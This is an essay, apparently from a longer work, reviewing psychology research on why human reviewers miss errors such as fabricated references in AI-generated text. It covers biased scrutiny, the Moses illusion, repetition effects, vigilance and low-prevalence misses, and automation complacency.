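### How belief changes the amount of scrutiny

The usual explanation for such results is that people look for flaws in unwelcome evidence but have no reason to start looking when the evidence is welcome. A reader can therefore be strict with one study and easy on the next without deciding to be unfair.

Much of this work builds on a famous experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the penalty. The experimenters varied which design went with which finding, so that the quality of the design could not explain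 any preference students had for one conclusion.

Students then read criticisms of each study and rated how well the researchers had carried it out, from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the favourable study 1.5 and the unfavourable one −1.6. Opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3 respectively. Guess and Coppock (2020) used the same materials and questions in an online experiment with 118 people and found similar gaps between the two ratings. The gap was 3.2 points among supporters, compared with 3.1 in the original study, and 2.8 among opponents, compared with 1.8.

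The original experiment is better known for the claim that mixed evidence drives people further apart. Students on both sides said that reading the two studies had strengthened their views. But every student had read both studies, so there was no comparison group for measuring the evidence's effect. Guess and Coppock randomly gave other participants different amounts of evidence for and against, and found that people on both sides moved their beliefs in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) also found that people with moderate views only occasionally became more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

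People can evidently learn from a study even when they rate it poorly. That is reassuring for public debate but less so for peer review, where reviewers' ratings determine whether a paper gets published.

Those students didn't have to find flaws themselves, because the experimenters supplied the criticisms. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) timed 54 students reading short arguments on seven disputed issues, to see whether people search harder for flaws in arguments they disagree with. Each argument had one premise and a conclusion, for example that executing murderers ensures they never commit another crime, so the death penalty should stay. The instructions told students to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they agreed with it.

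The warning did not work. On five of the seven issues, students rated unwelcome arguments about half as strong as welcome ones and spent longer reading the unwelcome ones. Later, given three minutes to write down their thoughts about a conclusion, they generally wrote more about unwelcome conclusions, mostly to rebut them. On the other two issues, death sentences for minors and blood alcohol checks, neither the ratings nor the reading times differed reliably.

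Edwards and Smith propose that reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the conclusion conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches memory for facts and arguments against it, then adds whatever turns up to the final judgement. If the conclusion fits, the reader skips the search. Students wrote down more thoughts about the arguments they disagreed with, which helps to rule out the simpler explanation that people just know more arguments for their own side. Knowing more arguments would affect how they judge every argument, but it wouldn't explain why they had more thoughts about the unwelcome ones.

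*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* reports the same habit of countering unwelcome arguments about gun control and affirmative action. When participants could choose whose arguments to read, they also sought out their own side's. A reviewer choosing which references to open could similarly check only the ones likely to support the paper.

This explanation fits Mahoney's referees well. A referee who dislikes the result goes back to the methods and can notice the problem with the eight children there. But disagreement won't expose every kind of fault. A referee can't tell from memory whether a reference exists, so even a hostile one has to look it up, as the plaintiffs' lawyers did with Hancock's sources.

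Koehler (1993) tested whether scientific training prevents this kind of bias. His first experiment involved advanced graduate students in the sciences. In the second, practising scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception, the supposed ability to gain information without the known senses, judged a hypothetical study of the subject. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) describes how he found these scientists through parapsychological and sceptical organisations. In both experiments, participants rated research more highly when it agreed with their views.

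The difference was larger for broad verdicts, such as the overall quality of the method, than for narrow ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. This matters when designing a review form, because a referee can more easily let the conclusion decide whether a study is "good" than whether the experimenters assigned patients at random.

### When it makes sense to trust what fits

A referee could reply that this is good judgement. If a thermometer shows −10°C in Rome on a July afternoon, a sensible person suspects the thermometer. Someone with good grounds for a belief should likewise think less of a study that contradicts it. Koehler offered a statistical defence of this kind, though he also gave arguments against judging science that way. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even people whose opinions move further apart after reading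 the same evidence may have evaluated it without bias.

Suppose a referee is 90% sure, for good reasons, that a treatment works. A new study is as likely to be sound as worthless. Sound studies reach the right answer 90% of the time, and worthless ones do so half the time, like a coin toss. A sound study will report that the treatment works with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and a worthless one with probability 0.5. Before reading the result, the referee gives the study a 50% chance of being sound. Afterwards the chance is

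0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5) ≈ 62% if the study says that the treatment works

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5) ≈ 26% if it says that the treatment doesn't work

So a fair referee can rate identical methods differently because of the results, and Mahoney's gap of 1.8 points doesn't by itself prove irrationality. But this defence is weaker for his referees than for most, because whether prizes undermine interest was the question in dispute.

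The argument works because worthless studies often give the wrong answer, so a surprising answer is a sign of a worthless study. Fabricated support gives no such sign. A language model that writes a correct conclusion and then invents a study to go with it will invent one that agrees. Among studies made up to support a conclusion the referee already accepts, the share with a welcome result isn't a half but practically all of them. With 1 in place of 0.5, the chance that a study with a welcome result is sound becomes

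0.82 / (0.82 + 1) ≈ 45%

which is slightly lower than the 50% the referee started with. Agreement has stopped counting in the study's favour. Real reviewers would start from a much smaller chance of fabrication than one in two, but the direction of the change would be the same.

Busy referees have reason to spend most of their time on surprising papers when the faults they are looking for distort the results, because a strange result then shows where to look. This does not help them find faults that leave the conclusion intact. Eight children cannot be divided evenly into triads whether or not the prizes worked, and a true statement about lilies and cats looks the same when the study cited for it is invented.

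Readers treat a published study as evidence independent of what its referees already thought. If the referees passed it because it agreed with them, readers may mistake the referees' opinion for a new finding, and the next referee will be a little surer of that opinion.

### Does better reasoning widen the gap?

People who reason well might be expected to notice when they are being unfair. An influential experiment suggested that they just get better at defending their side. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results to interpret in 2013. For some, the table showed whether a skin cream had cured a rash. For others, it showed whether crime had gone up or down in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates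 the task with these invented figures:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Cities with gun control did better, with crime rising in 223 of 298 (75%), compared with 107 of 128 (84%) of the cities without it. At a glance, gun control looks harmful because crime rose in more of the cities that had it, but there were far more of those cities in total.

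In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. Among those in the top tenth for numeracy, or skill with numbers, 75% answered correctly when the problem was about a skin cream, but only 57% did when it was about a gun ban. Numeracy helped liberal Democrats mainly when the correct answer was that the ban had reduced crime, and conservative Republicans mainly when the correct answer was that it had increased crime. The gap between the two sides was therefore widest among the most numerate.

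Kahan and colleagues attribute this to unequal scrutiny. Participants who like the answer that the big numbers suggest accept it, while those who dislike it have a reason to do the sums, though only the numerate will do them correctly. If the same is true of reviewers, the most capable would also have the largest gap between how often they catch errors in results they dislike and in results they favour.

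Most later experiments did not find that political divisions widened with numeracy. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) list one independent team that reproduced the effect in Australia, six that did not and three with mixed results. One of the six was Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), who asked 746 western Europeans about immigration for *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*. Participants did better when the answer suited their politics, but the highly numerate were no more divided than anyone else.

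The original team had blamed such failures on small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested a representative sample of 2,355 Americans on gun control and four other disputed topics. They agreed beforehand with one of the original researchers that the sample was suitable, and they published their analysis plan in advance. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate participants did better than less numerate ones, by the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, politics made if anything less difference to the answers of more numerate participants.

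The safest reading is that skilled people get more answers right but still do better when the right answer is one they welcome. A skilled reviewer would then miss fewer errors than an unskilled one, but would still miss more in papers whose conclusions they liked. It is less certain that this applies to specialists, because none of these experiments tested knowledge of the subject. In Edwards and Smith's survey, students who said they knew more about an issue also felt more strongly about it, so specialists may have stronger convictions about their own field as well as more knowledge of it.

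Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used a similar table on whether Muslim prayer rooms affect support for Islamic extremism. Adding the percentages to the table reduced the bias substantially, while a written explanation of how to do the calculation reduced it only slightly. Participants who did not want to work out an unwelcome answer were often willing to accept one they were shown. A reference list that showed which entries matched a real publication might help reviewers in the same way, since they would not have to become suspicious before checking.

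### Can referees learn to find more errors?

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, tested training in a trial with 607 of its referees. Some attended a one-day workshop, some received a package to study at home, and the rest got no training. Over several months, the researchers sent all of them the same three papers, each a real report of a clinical trial into which the researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors before training.

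Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, had earlier found that the training helped referees find only slightly more errors. On the first paper they reviewed afterwards, referees who had studied at home found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors and those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, against 2.13 for untrained referees. The trained referees found at most about one more error, and still missed about six. On the last paper, roughly six months later, their lead was small and no longer statistically significant. Most referees had expected the training to improve their reviews.

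Trained referees also recommended rejection more often (92% and 84% for the paper they reviewed after training, against 76% for untrained referees), which was the right verdict on papers this bad. The training may have made them stricter more than it made them better at finding errors.

The scores probably understate referees' ability to find errors. As Schroter and colleagues point out, some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. But that can't explain the poor performance of those who didn't reject. They found fewer errors than the others, and on each paper fewer than 40% of them reported that the randomisation was biased, compared with over 60% of those who rejected. This looks like Mahoney's pattern, in which approval and missed errors go together, but here missing the errors could have led to the approval, since a referee who overlooks them has little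 reason to reject.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, including the one at the *BMJ*, and found that training, mentoring and feedback from editors had no overall effect on the quality of reviews. The trials' results varied widely and many participants dropped out, so a modest benefit is still possible.

The *BMJ* course taught referees what to look for in a clinical trial, which is a different skill from checking results they like as closely as results they dislike. Every referee read the same version of each paper, so the trial couldn't show whether training makes referees check the two more evenly. Longer education may do more to help referees find errors in general. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, although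 people who choose to study statistics for years may have been careful readers already.

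## Facts that readers know and fail to apply

Readers can miss an error even when they have no stake in the conclusion and already know the fact that would expose it. Most people say "two" if someone asks them how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though nearly all of them know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this mistake the Moses illusion. It is an example of knowledge neglect, the more general failure to use what one knows.

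Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants were warned that some questions might be faulty and impossible to answer. They still answered 52.3% of the four faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, despite having the knowledge to object. On the Moses question, 80% missed the error and later correctly named Noah, according to the psychologist Lisa Fazio in The Conversation (2018).

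Most people who answer a question with a wrong name in it seem to miss the error, rather than notice it and politely answer the question the speaker must have meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this by telling some participants to object to faulty questions and others to overlook small errors and just answer. The second task was easier, but it should have been harder if people were noticing the errors and choosing to ignore them, because that takes an extra step.

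Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and made it easy to object by offering "can't say" as an answer to every question. The students chose it for 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones. They picked the tempting answer for 49% of the faulty questions, though some of them may not have known the relevant fact. In later experiments, participants could win or lose money on their answers, and the illusion became only slightly weaker, so carelessness explains little of it.

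### How a near match escapes notice

The illusion depends on how closely the wrong name resembles the right one. Nobody falls for it when the question names Nixon instead of Moses. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures whom God gave commands involving water, and their names have the same first vowel and the same number of syllables.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, describe the leading explanation. Readers first compare the sentence roughly with what they remember, and they inspect the individual words only if the two don't seem to match. An ark, pairs of animals and a biblical patriarch match the story well enough, so readers don't inspect the words, even though they know the story is about Noah.

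A rough comparison is usually good enough. Marsh and Yang (2017) point out in *Believing Things That Are Not True* that everyday speech is full of slips, and a listener who stopped to examine each one would struggle to follow a conversation. However, people are less tolerant of errors that are further from the truth.

The two-stage account may understate how much readers notice. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) proposes that both correct and incorrect intuitions influence the response. On this view, someone who answers "two" may also have a faint sense that something is wrong, and a reviewer could learn to take that sense seriously.

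The position of the error also matters. When Erickson and Mattson turned their questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether they were true, participants accepted only 26.5% of the faulty ones. The question about the ark directs attention to the number of animals and presupposes the name, whereas the statement puts the name first and participants have to judge whether the whole sentence is true.

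### Specialists in their own field

Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested whether specialists escape the illusion in their own field, where they have met the facts many times. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, they asked biology and history graduate students questions from both subjects and told them to watch for errors. One history question asked in which US state the forty-niners, the prospectors of the California gold rush, were searching for oil. Fazio gives a biology example, a question about how many oxygen atoms water contains besides its two helium atoms.

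Biology students fell for fewer faulty questions about biology than about history, and history students showed the reverse, so the explanation can't be that one group was brighter or more careful. Students were also less likely to repeat an error later if it came from their own field.

The students still missed some errors in their own field, even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined them. They had almost certainly read the wrong words, so their mistake was failing to compare them with what they knew. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes use a shortcut to judge whether a statement is true instead of recalling the fact.

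This is more direct evidence about expertise than the reference audits could give, because the same people were specialists on one set of questions and outsiders on the other. It probably overstates how well specialists review references, though, because they know the composition of water far better than they know every article in their field.

People without special training also often fail to apply what they know. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) describes a study in which Duke undergraduates missed the error in 41% of faulty questions, although they knew enough to catch it. Typical questions were which museum houses Michelangelo's portrait of the Mona Lisa, and what follows "To be or not to be" in Macbeth's soliloquy.

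Readers also fail to apply what they know when they read longer texts. Fazio and her colleagues wrote short stories containing true and false statements. In one story, about a summer job at a planetarium, a character calls Saturn the largest planet. Some participants judged whether each sentence contained an error as they read. They caught about 30% of the errors, though their prior knowledge should have let them catch at least 70%.

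Readers of these stories also absorbed the errors. On a later quiz, they were less likely to name Jupiter as the largest planet and more likely to name Saturn. In one experiment, researchers had tested participants' knowledge two weeks earlier, and participants picked up false facts just as readily when they had known the right answer. A reviewer who overlooks a false detail may therefore repeat it later, believing they remember it from the literature.

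### Why repeated statements seem truer

People tend to find a statement more believable the second time they see it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants first rate how interesting some statements are. They then judge a longer list as true or false, and are more likely to call a statement true if they rated it earlier.

Repetition can raise people's belief in a false statement even when they know the correct answer. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found this effect with false statements about facts that participants knew. Researchers had long assumed that it occurred only when people didn't know the answer. Later experiments found an effect even with facts that practically everyone knows.

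To explain how this could happen, Fazio and colleagues compared two models of the order in which people use knowledge and fluency. Let *K* be the chance that a reader retrieves the relevant fact, *F* the chance that the statement's fluency leads the reader to call it true, and *G* the chance that a reader with nothing else to go on guesses "true". If knowledge comes first, fluency matters only when retrieval fails, so the chance of calling a false statement true is

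(1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

If fluency comes first, a reader who finds the statement fluent never consults memory, and the chance is

*F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

An example with invented numbers shows how much the order matters. Suppose a reader would retrieve the fact 90% of the time and otherwise guesses each answer equally often, and repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Order | Calls a new false statement true | Calls a repeated false statement true |
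|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | 5.5% | 6% |
| Fluency first | 14.5% | 24% |

If readers check a claim against what they know before relying on fluency (how easily they process the claim), the model predicts that a well-informed reader will be almost immune to repetition. If they rely on fluency first, the same reader should make far more mistakes, and repetition should raise the error rate by nearly ten percentage points. The 2015 data fitted the fluency-first model better, which is a problem for anyone relying on expert reviewers.

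That result now looks less secure. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) argues that the original comparison put the knowledge-first model at a disadvantage, partly because the model assumed that people retrieve the relevant fact as easily for a false statement as for a true one. A true statement resembles the fact in memory more closely than a false one does, so it makes the fact easier to recall. Once the researchers corrected the model, neither order clearly fitted the older data better.

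They then ran two new experiments. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible ones. Repetition had its smallest effect on the implausible falsehoods, as the knowledge-first model predicts, and the fluency-first model fitted poorly. In the second, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For example, the hint for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Relevant hints made students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the fluency-first model, but this time neither fitted well.

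Together, these experiments suggest that repetition slightly increases belief, and that knowledge usually outweighs this effect when the reader retrieves the right fact. This is somewhat reassuring for specialists reading claims about their own subject, but less so when the error is an invented reference. If several authors have copied a reference to an invented article, the article could come to seem familiar, and the reader would have little reason to distrust that familiarity.

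A single source can produce this familiarity. Marsh and Yang cite research in which people treated a claim repeated by one source much like a claim made by several. An AI-written report that states a finding in its summary, main text and conclusion still contains only one piece of support for it.

### Does harder reading help?

Repetition is only one way to make a text fluent. People rate "Osorno is in Chile" as truer in bold, high-contrast type than in faint type, and they find a saying more accurate when it rhymes. They are also more likely to believe that macadamia nuts are related to peaches when they see a photograph of macadamia nuts, which is no evidence of the relationship. Marsh and Yang think relying on fluency is sensible in most cases, because a true statement has countless false variations and people are more likely to have come across the true version than any one of the false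 ones.

A reference could work like the photograph of the nuts, by making a claim easier to process. Language models can fit an invented title closely to the sentence it supports, and people read words more easily when the context has prepared them for those words. A random photograph doesn't make a claim more believable, presumably because it doesn't fit the claim. But Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with links, even randomly chosen ones, so ease of processing can't be the only reason that references persuade.

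Readers might notice more errors when text is harder to read. Song and Schwarz asked 32 students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though in the Bible it was Noah who took them. The question appeared in either plain black Arial or a grey script that imitates brush strokes. In Arial, 88% answered "two", compared with 53% in the script. A second experiment asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua in the Bible, though the story is about Jonah. The share who answered with a whale or a fish fell from 47% in the easier type to 23% in the harder one.

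The script also made students doubt correct answers. The first experiment asked them which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. When the question was in plain type, 88% said Switzerland, but only 53% did when it was in the script. In the second experiment the drop was smaller and could have been chance. Song and Schwarz infer that people who struggle to read a question trust their first answer less, whether or not it is right. A reviewer made doubtful in this way might catch more invented references but would also waste time checking more real ones.

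*Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz* (Kwon, 2024), a later class project with 52 online participants, found a similar drop in wrong answers to the Moses question, from 92% to 69%. The script did not reliably increase "can't say" answers alone, but it did reliably increase the total when Kwon also counted other replies that showed people had noticed the error. It had no clear effect on answers to the question about Switzerland. All three experiments were small, so the size of any benefit is uncertain.

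Larger tests on reasoning problems have found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts. In the best-known experiment, people had solved counterintuitive maths problems more often when the font was hard to read. In problems of this kind, a wrong answer comes to mind at once. If a mug and a spoon cost £11 together and the mug costs £10 more than the spoon, most people's first thought is that the spoon costs £1, when it costs 50p. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the result and found that the fonts slowed people slightly but had no effect on the number of correct solutions (*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, 2015). Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich found no benefit either, whatever people's skill with numbers (*Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, 2020).

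Recalling Noah's name is a different task from solving a maths problem, so hard-to-read type may still help readers a little to catch errors when doing so requires only memory. But it is a poor basis for a review procedure, especially as reviewers would presumably get used to it.

Fazio's attempts to make readers more careful often failed too. When she and her colleagues slowed down a recording of a story to give listeners more time to think, the listeners later repeated more of its errors. Printing the critical facts in red and telling readers to pay special attention to them also backfired. The only approach that seemed to help was having people act as fact-checkers, either by marking false statements as they edited the story or by judging whether each sentence was true.

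### A real author and an invented paper

These experiments used short questions, single statements and stories, not AI reports, and participants answered from memory. A reviewer can look things up. Still, the same rough matching could affect a reviewer who reads a passage like this one, written for illustration:

A misleading question can change what a witness remembers. "Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory", a 1978 paper by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, reports that many people who had seen a stop sign remembered a yield sign after a question mentioned one.

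The 1979 paper does not exist, but Loftus is a real psychologist, famous for showing that questions can distort memory. She and Palmer published a well-known experiment in 1974 on how a question's wording affects people's estimates of a car's speed. The road sign experiment is also real, but Loftus published it in 1978 with David Miller and Helen Burns, under a different title.

A memory researcher would find nearly everything in the passage familiar. The finding, the lead author, the co-author and the decade are all right or nearly right, and only the combination is wrong. A researcher who knows who ran the road-sign experiment could still miss the error, just as someone who knows that Noah built the ark can miss it when a question names Moses instead. Almost anyone would have noticed if the passage had credited the paper to Marie Curie, who has no connection to memory research.

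Another researcher might know Loftus's work in general but not remember who ran which experiment. Nothing in the passage would contradict what that person remembers, so only a search for the title would expose the invented paper.

Neither researcher has to want the passage to be true, which distinguishes knowledge neglect from the unequal scrutiny that Mahoney found among referees. Knowledge neglect could help explain why even some referees who disliked the results failed to notice that eight children had been divided into threes. The two problems can also occur together. Someone who has taught the road-sign experiment for years may neither notice the error nor see a reason to check.

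## Rare errors and reliable machines

Faults were common in the experiments described so far. Half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions were faulty, and every paper in the *BMJ* trial contained errors. Reviewers meet far fewer in their ordinary work. Topaz and colleagues found that one paper in 277 contained a fabricated reference in early 2026. At that rate, a referee who reads ten papers a year would come across one about every 28 years.

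Research on how people watch for rare events began with radar. In 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why air force operators were missing German submarines on their screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). In sessions of about two hours, volunteers watched a large dial whose single hand jumped forward about once a second. They had to press a button whenever the hand made a double jump, which happened around 12 times in half an hour. Volunteers caught noticeably fewer double jumps after the first half hour, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people couldn't stay attentive for the whole session.

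Other laboratories found the same decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) describes an early experiment in which people also responded more slowly as a 40- to 50-minute session went on, but improved after an interruption. Telling people at intervals how well they are doing helps too. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports that, in an 18-minute task, people's ability to tell signals from non-signals fell by a standardised 0.40 with such feedback and 1.09 without it.

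An invented reference stays on the page for as long as the reviewer cares to look, unlike Mackworth's signals, which vanished in a moment. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested whether people also miss rare things that stay in view. They asked non-experts to search for tools in cluttered images, similar to X-rays of luggage, with no time limit on each image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of tools people missed rose fourfold when the share of images containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%.

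Specialists have the same difficulty in their daily work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

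The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic because they believed the patients there were real. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* points out that the 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate, because the researchers picked the cases specially.

### Failing to see a fault or hesitating to report it

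A person can miss more targets for two reasons. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from something harmless, may have fallen. Or their threshold may have risen, meaning they see as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting anything. False alarms help distinguish the two, because they tend to rise when sensitivity falls, whereas they drop when the threshold rises.

Researchers calculate the two from the hit rate *H* (the share of targets reported) and the false alarm rate *F* (the share of harmless items reported):

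sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Here *z* turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Applying the formulas to the overall rates from Evans and colleagues gives a rough idea of what changed.

| Setting | Cancers reported | Healthy scans reported | Sensitivity | Threshold |
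|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The threshold was higher in the clinic. Sensitivity also looks lower there, but that may be chance, because there were only 50 cancers and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

A larger body of evidence suggests that people miss rare targets because their threshold for reporting one rises. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, thresholds rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the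 eligible comparisons had usable data.

Feedback after every item made the shift larger. People who keep hearing that they were right to report nothing become even more reluctant to report anything. Most reviewers of AI output never learn whether they were right, so laboratory studies that give constant feedback may exaggerate the shift in these reviewers.

Some researchers dispute that the threshold is the main cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. In some laboratory tasks, people also get so used to pressing the "absent" button that they press it before they have finished looking. The question is especially hard to settle for tasks like Mackworth's. *Beyond detection rate* explains that if people raise almost no false alarms to begin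 with, the false-alarm rate can hardly fall further, so a higher threshold looks just like lower sensitivity.

What a reviewer should do depends on why they miss errors. If their attention has drifted, they need a break. A reviewer with a high threshold notices that a reference looks slightly odd but, after a hundred sound ones, assumes it is sound too. That reviewer could look up more of the doubtful ones. A radiologist can't lower the threshold so freely, because each false alarm calls a healthy woman back for more tests, whereas a false alarm about a reference wastes only a few minutes.

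People also seem to adjust to how rare each kind of target is. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of an airport security game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who often finds exaggerated claims in AI reports may stay alert to them but miss the occasional working link that leads to the wrong paper.

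### The gorilla in the lung scan

People can also miss something large because they are looking for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. The researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not notice it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at its location.

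*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) recounts that four radiologists saw the gorilla and none of the non-radiologists did. Expertise may have helped a little, but a difference of four people is weak evidence. Results from other fields conflict. Skilled basketball players are more likely than beginners to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through a game, but the 2023 study found that fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla in a print more often than novices did. The researchers thought this was probably a sign of skill, since experts learn to ignore what doesn't matter to the comparison.

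The radiologists had not been asked to look for a gorilla, and missing one would not harm a patient. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) describes similar studies that used abnormalities that do matter to patients, such as a large breast mass. The gorilla result also suggests another explanation for the NeurIPS reference to "Firstname Lastname". A reviewer may have looked directly at that line while thinking about something else, such as whether the paper cited the right competing work.

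Finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to notice the next. Schroter and colleagues suspected that referees were also less likely to notice further errors once they had found enough to reject a paper. A reviewer who has corrected a wrong page number may likewise feel that they have finished checking the reference list.

### When the machine is usually right

Unlike radiologists and luggage screeners, who do the searching themselves, a reviewer of AI output is often checking a kind of work that a machine has already done well many times. Researchers on complacency study this situation.

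Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) put people in a simplified flight simulator. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults, and they had to step in whenever the system missed one. For some participants, the system's reliability stayed the same, and for others it alternated between high and low. People with the constant system caught about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four fifths for people with the variable one. When participants had nothing to do but watch the gauges, they caught nearly all of them, so the faults weren't hard to see.

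Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) later reviewed this research and concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They found automation bias in experts too, and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Experiments on doctors given wrong AI advice test that claim more directly. If that claim is right, a notice telling reviewers to check AI output carefully will do little.

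Other researchers objected to the word "complacency", which implies that the person has done something wrong. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that missing a fault does not prove this, because even someone who divides attention between several tasks in the best possible way will miss some. To show that someone was complacent, an experimenter has to work out how much checking would have been best and show that the person did less.

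An example with invented costs shows how the answer depends on the machine. Suppose that looking up a reference takes five minutes, and that an invented reference that gets through wastes ten hours of other people's time. If *p* is the chance that a reference is invented, a check is worthwhile when

*p* × 600 minutes > 5 minutes

or when more than one reference in 120 is invented. By Zhao and colleagues' estimates for August 2025, checking every reference would be worthwhile on SSRN, where about one in 52 was invented, but not in PubMed Central, where it was about one in 370. Someone who checks fewer references in PubMed Central may be using time sensibly.

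This defence has limits. Checking takes the five minutes from the reviewer, but strangers lose the ten hours if an error gets through, so the reviewer has reason to check less than would be best for everyone. A reviewer who has stopped checking also can't tell if the machine has got worse. And the defence justifies checking less because the machine is reliable, not because the reviewer likes its conclusion, since agreement is no reason to lower *p*.

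### Checking figures that an AI has extracted

The experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues mention tested several of these ideas on a task closer to AI review. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. The researchers scored participants on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

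Participants who first saw three correct figures caught later errors about as often as those who first saw three wrong ones. But three figures is a short run, and the later errors were too frequent for participants to come to trust the machine. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no clear difference.

Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed (68%, against 66% for the others). The extra work seems to have raised their threshold for reporting an error, without rarity playing any part. A journal that asks referees to find the correct source for every reference they query could expect fewer queries.

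Participants caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, such as one with two digits swapped, and about 77% of real figures taken from the wrong year or category. They could find both kinds by comparing the figure with the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count, though specialists would presumably have done better on these.

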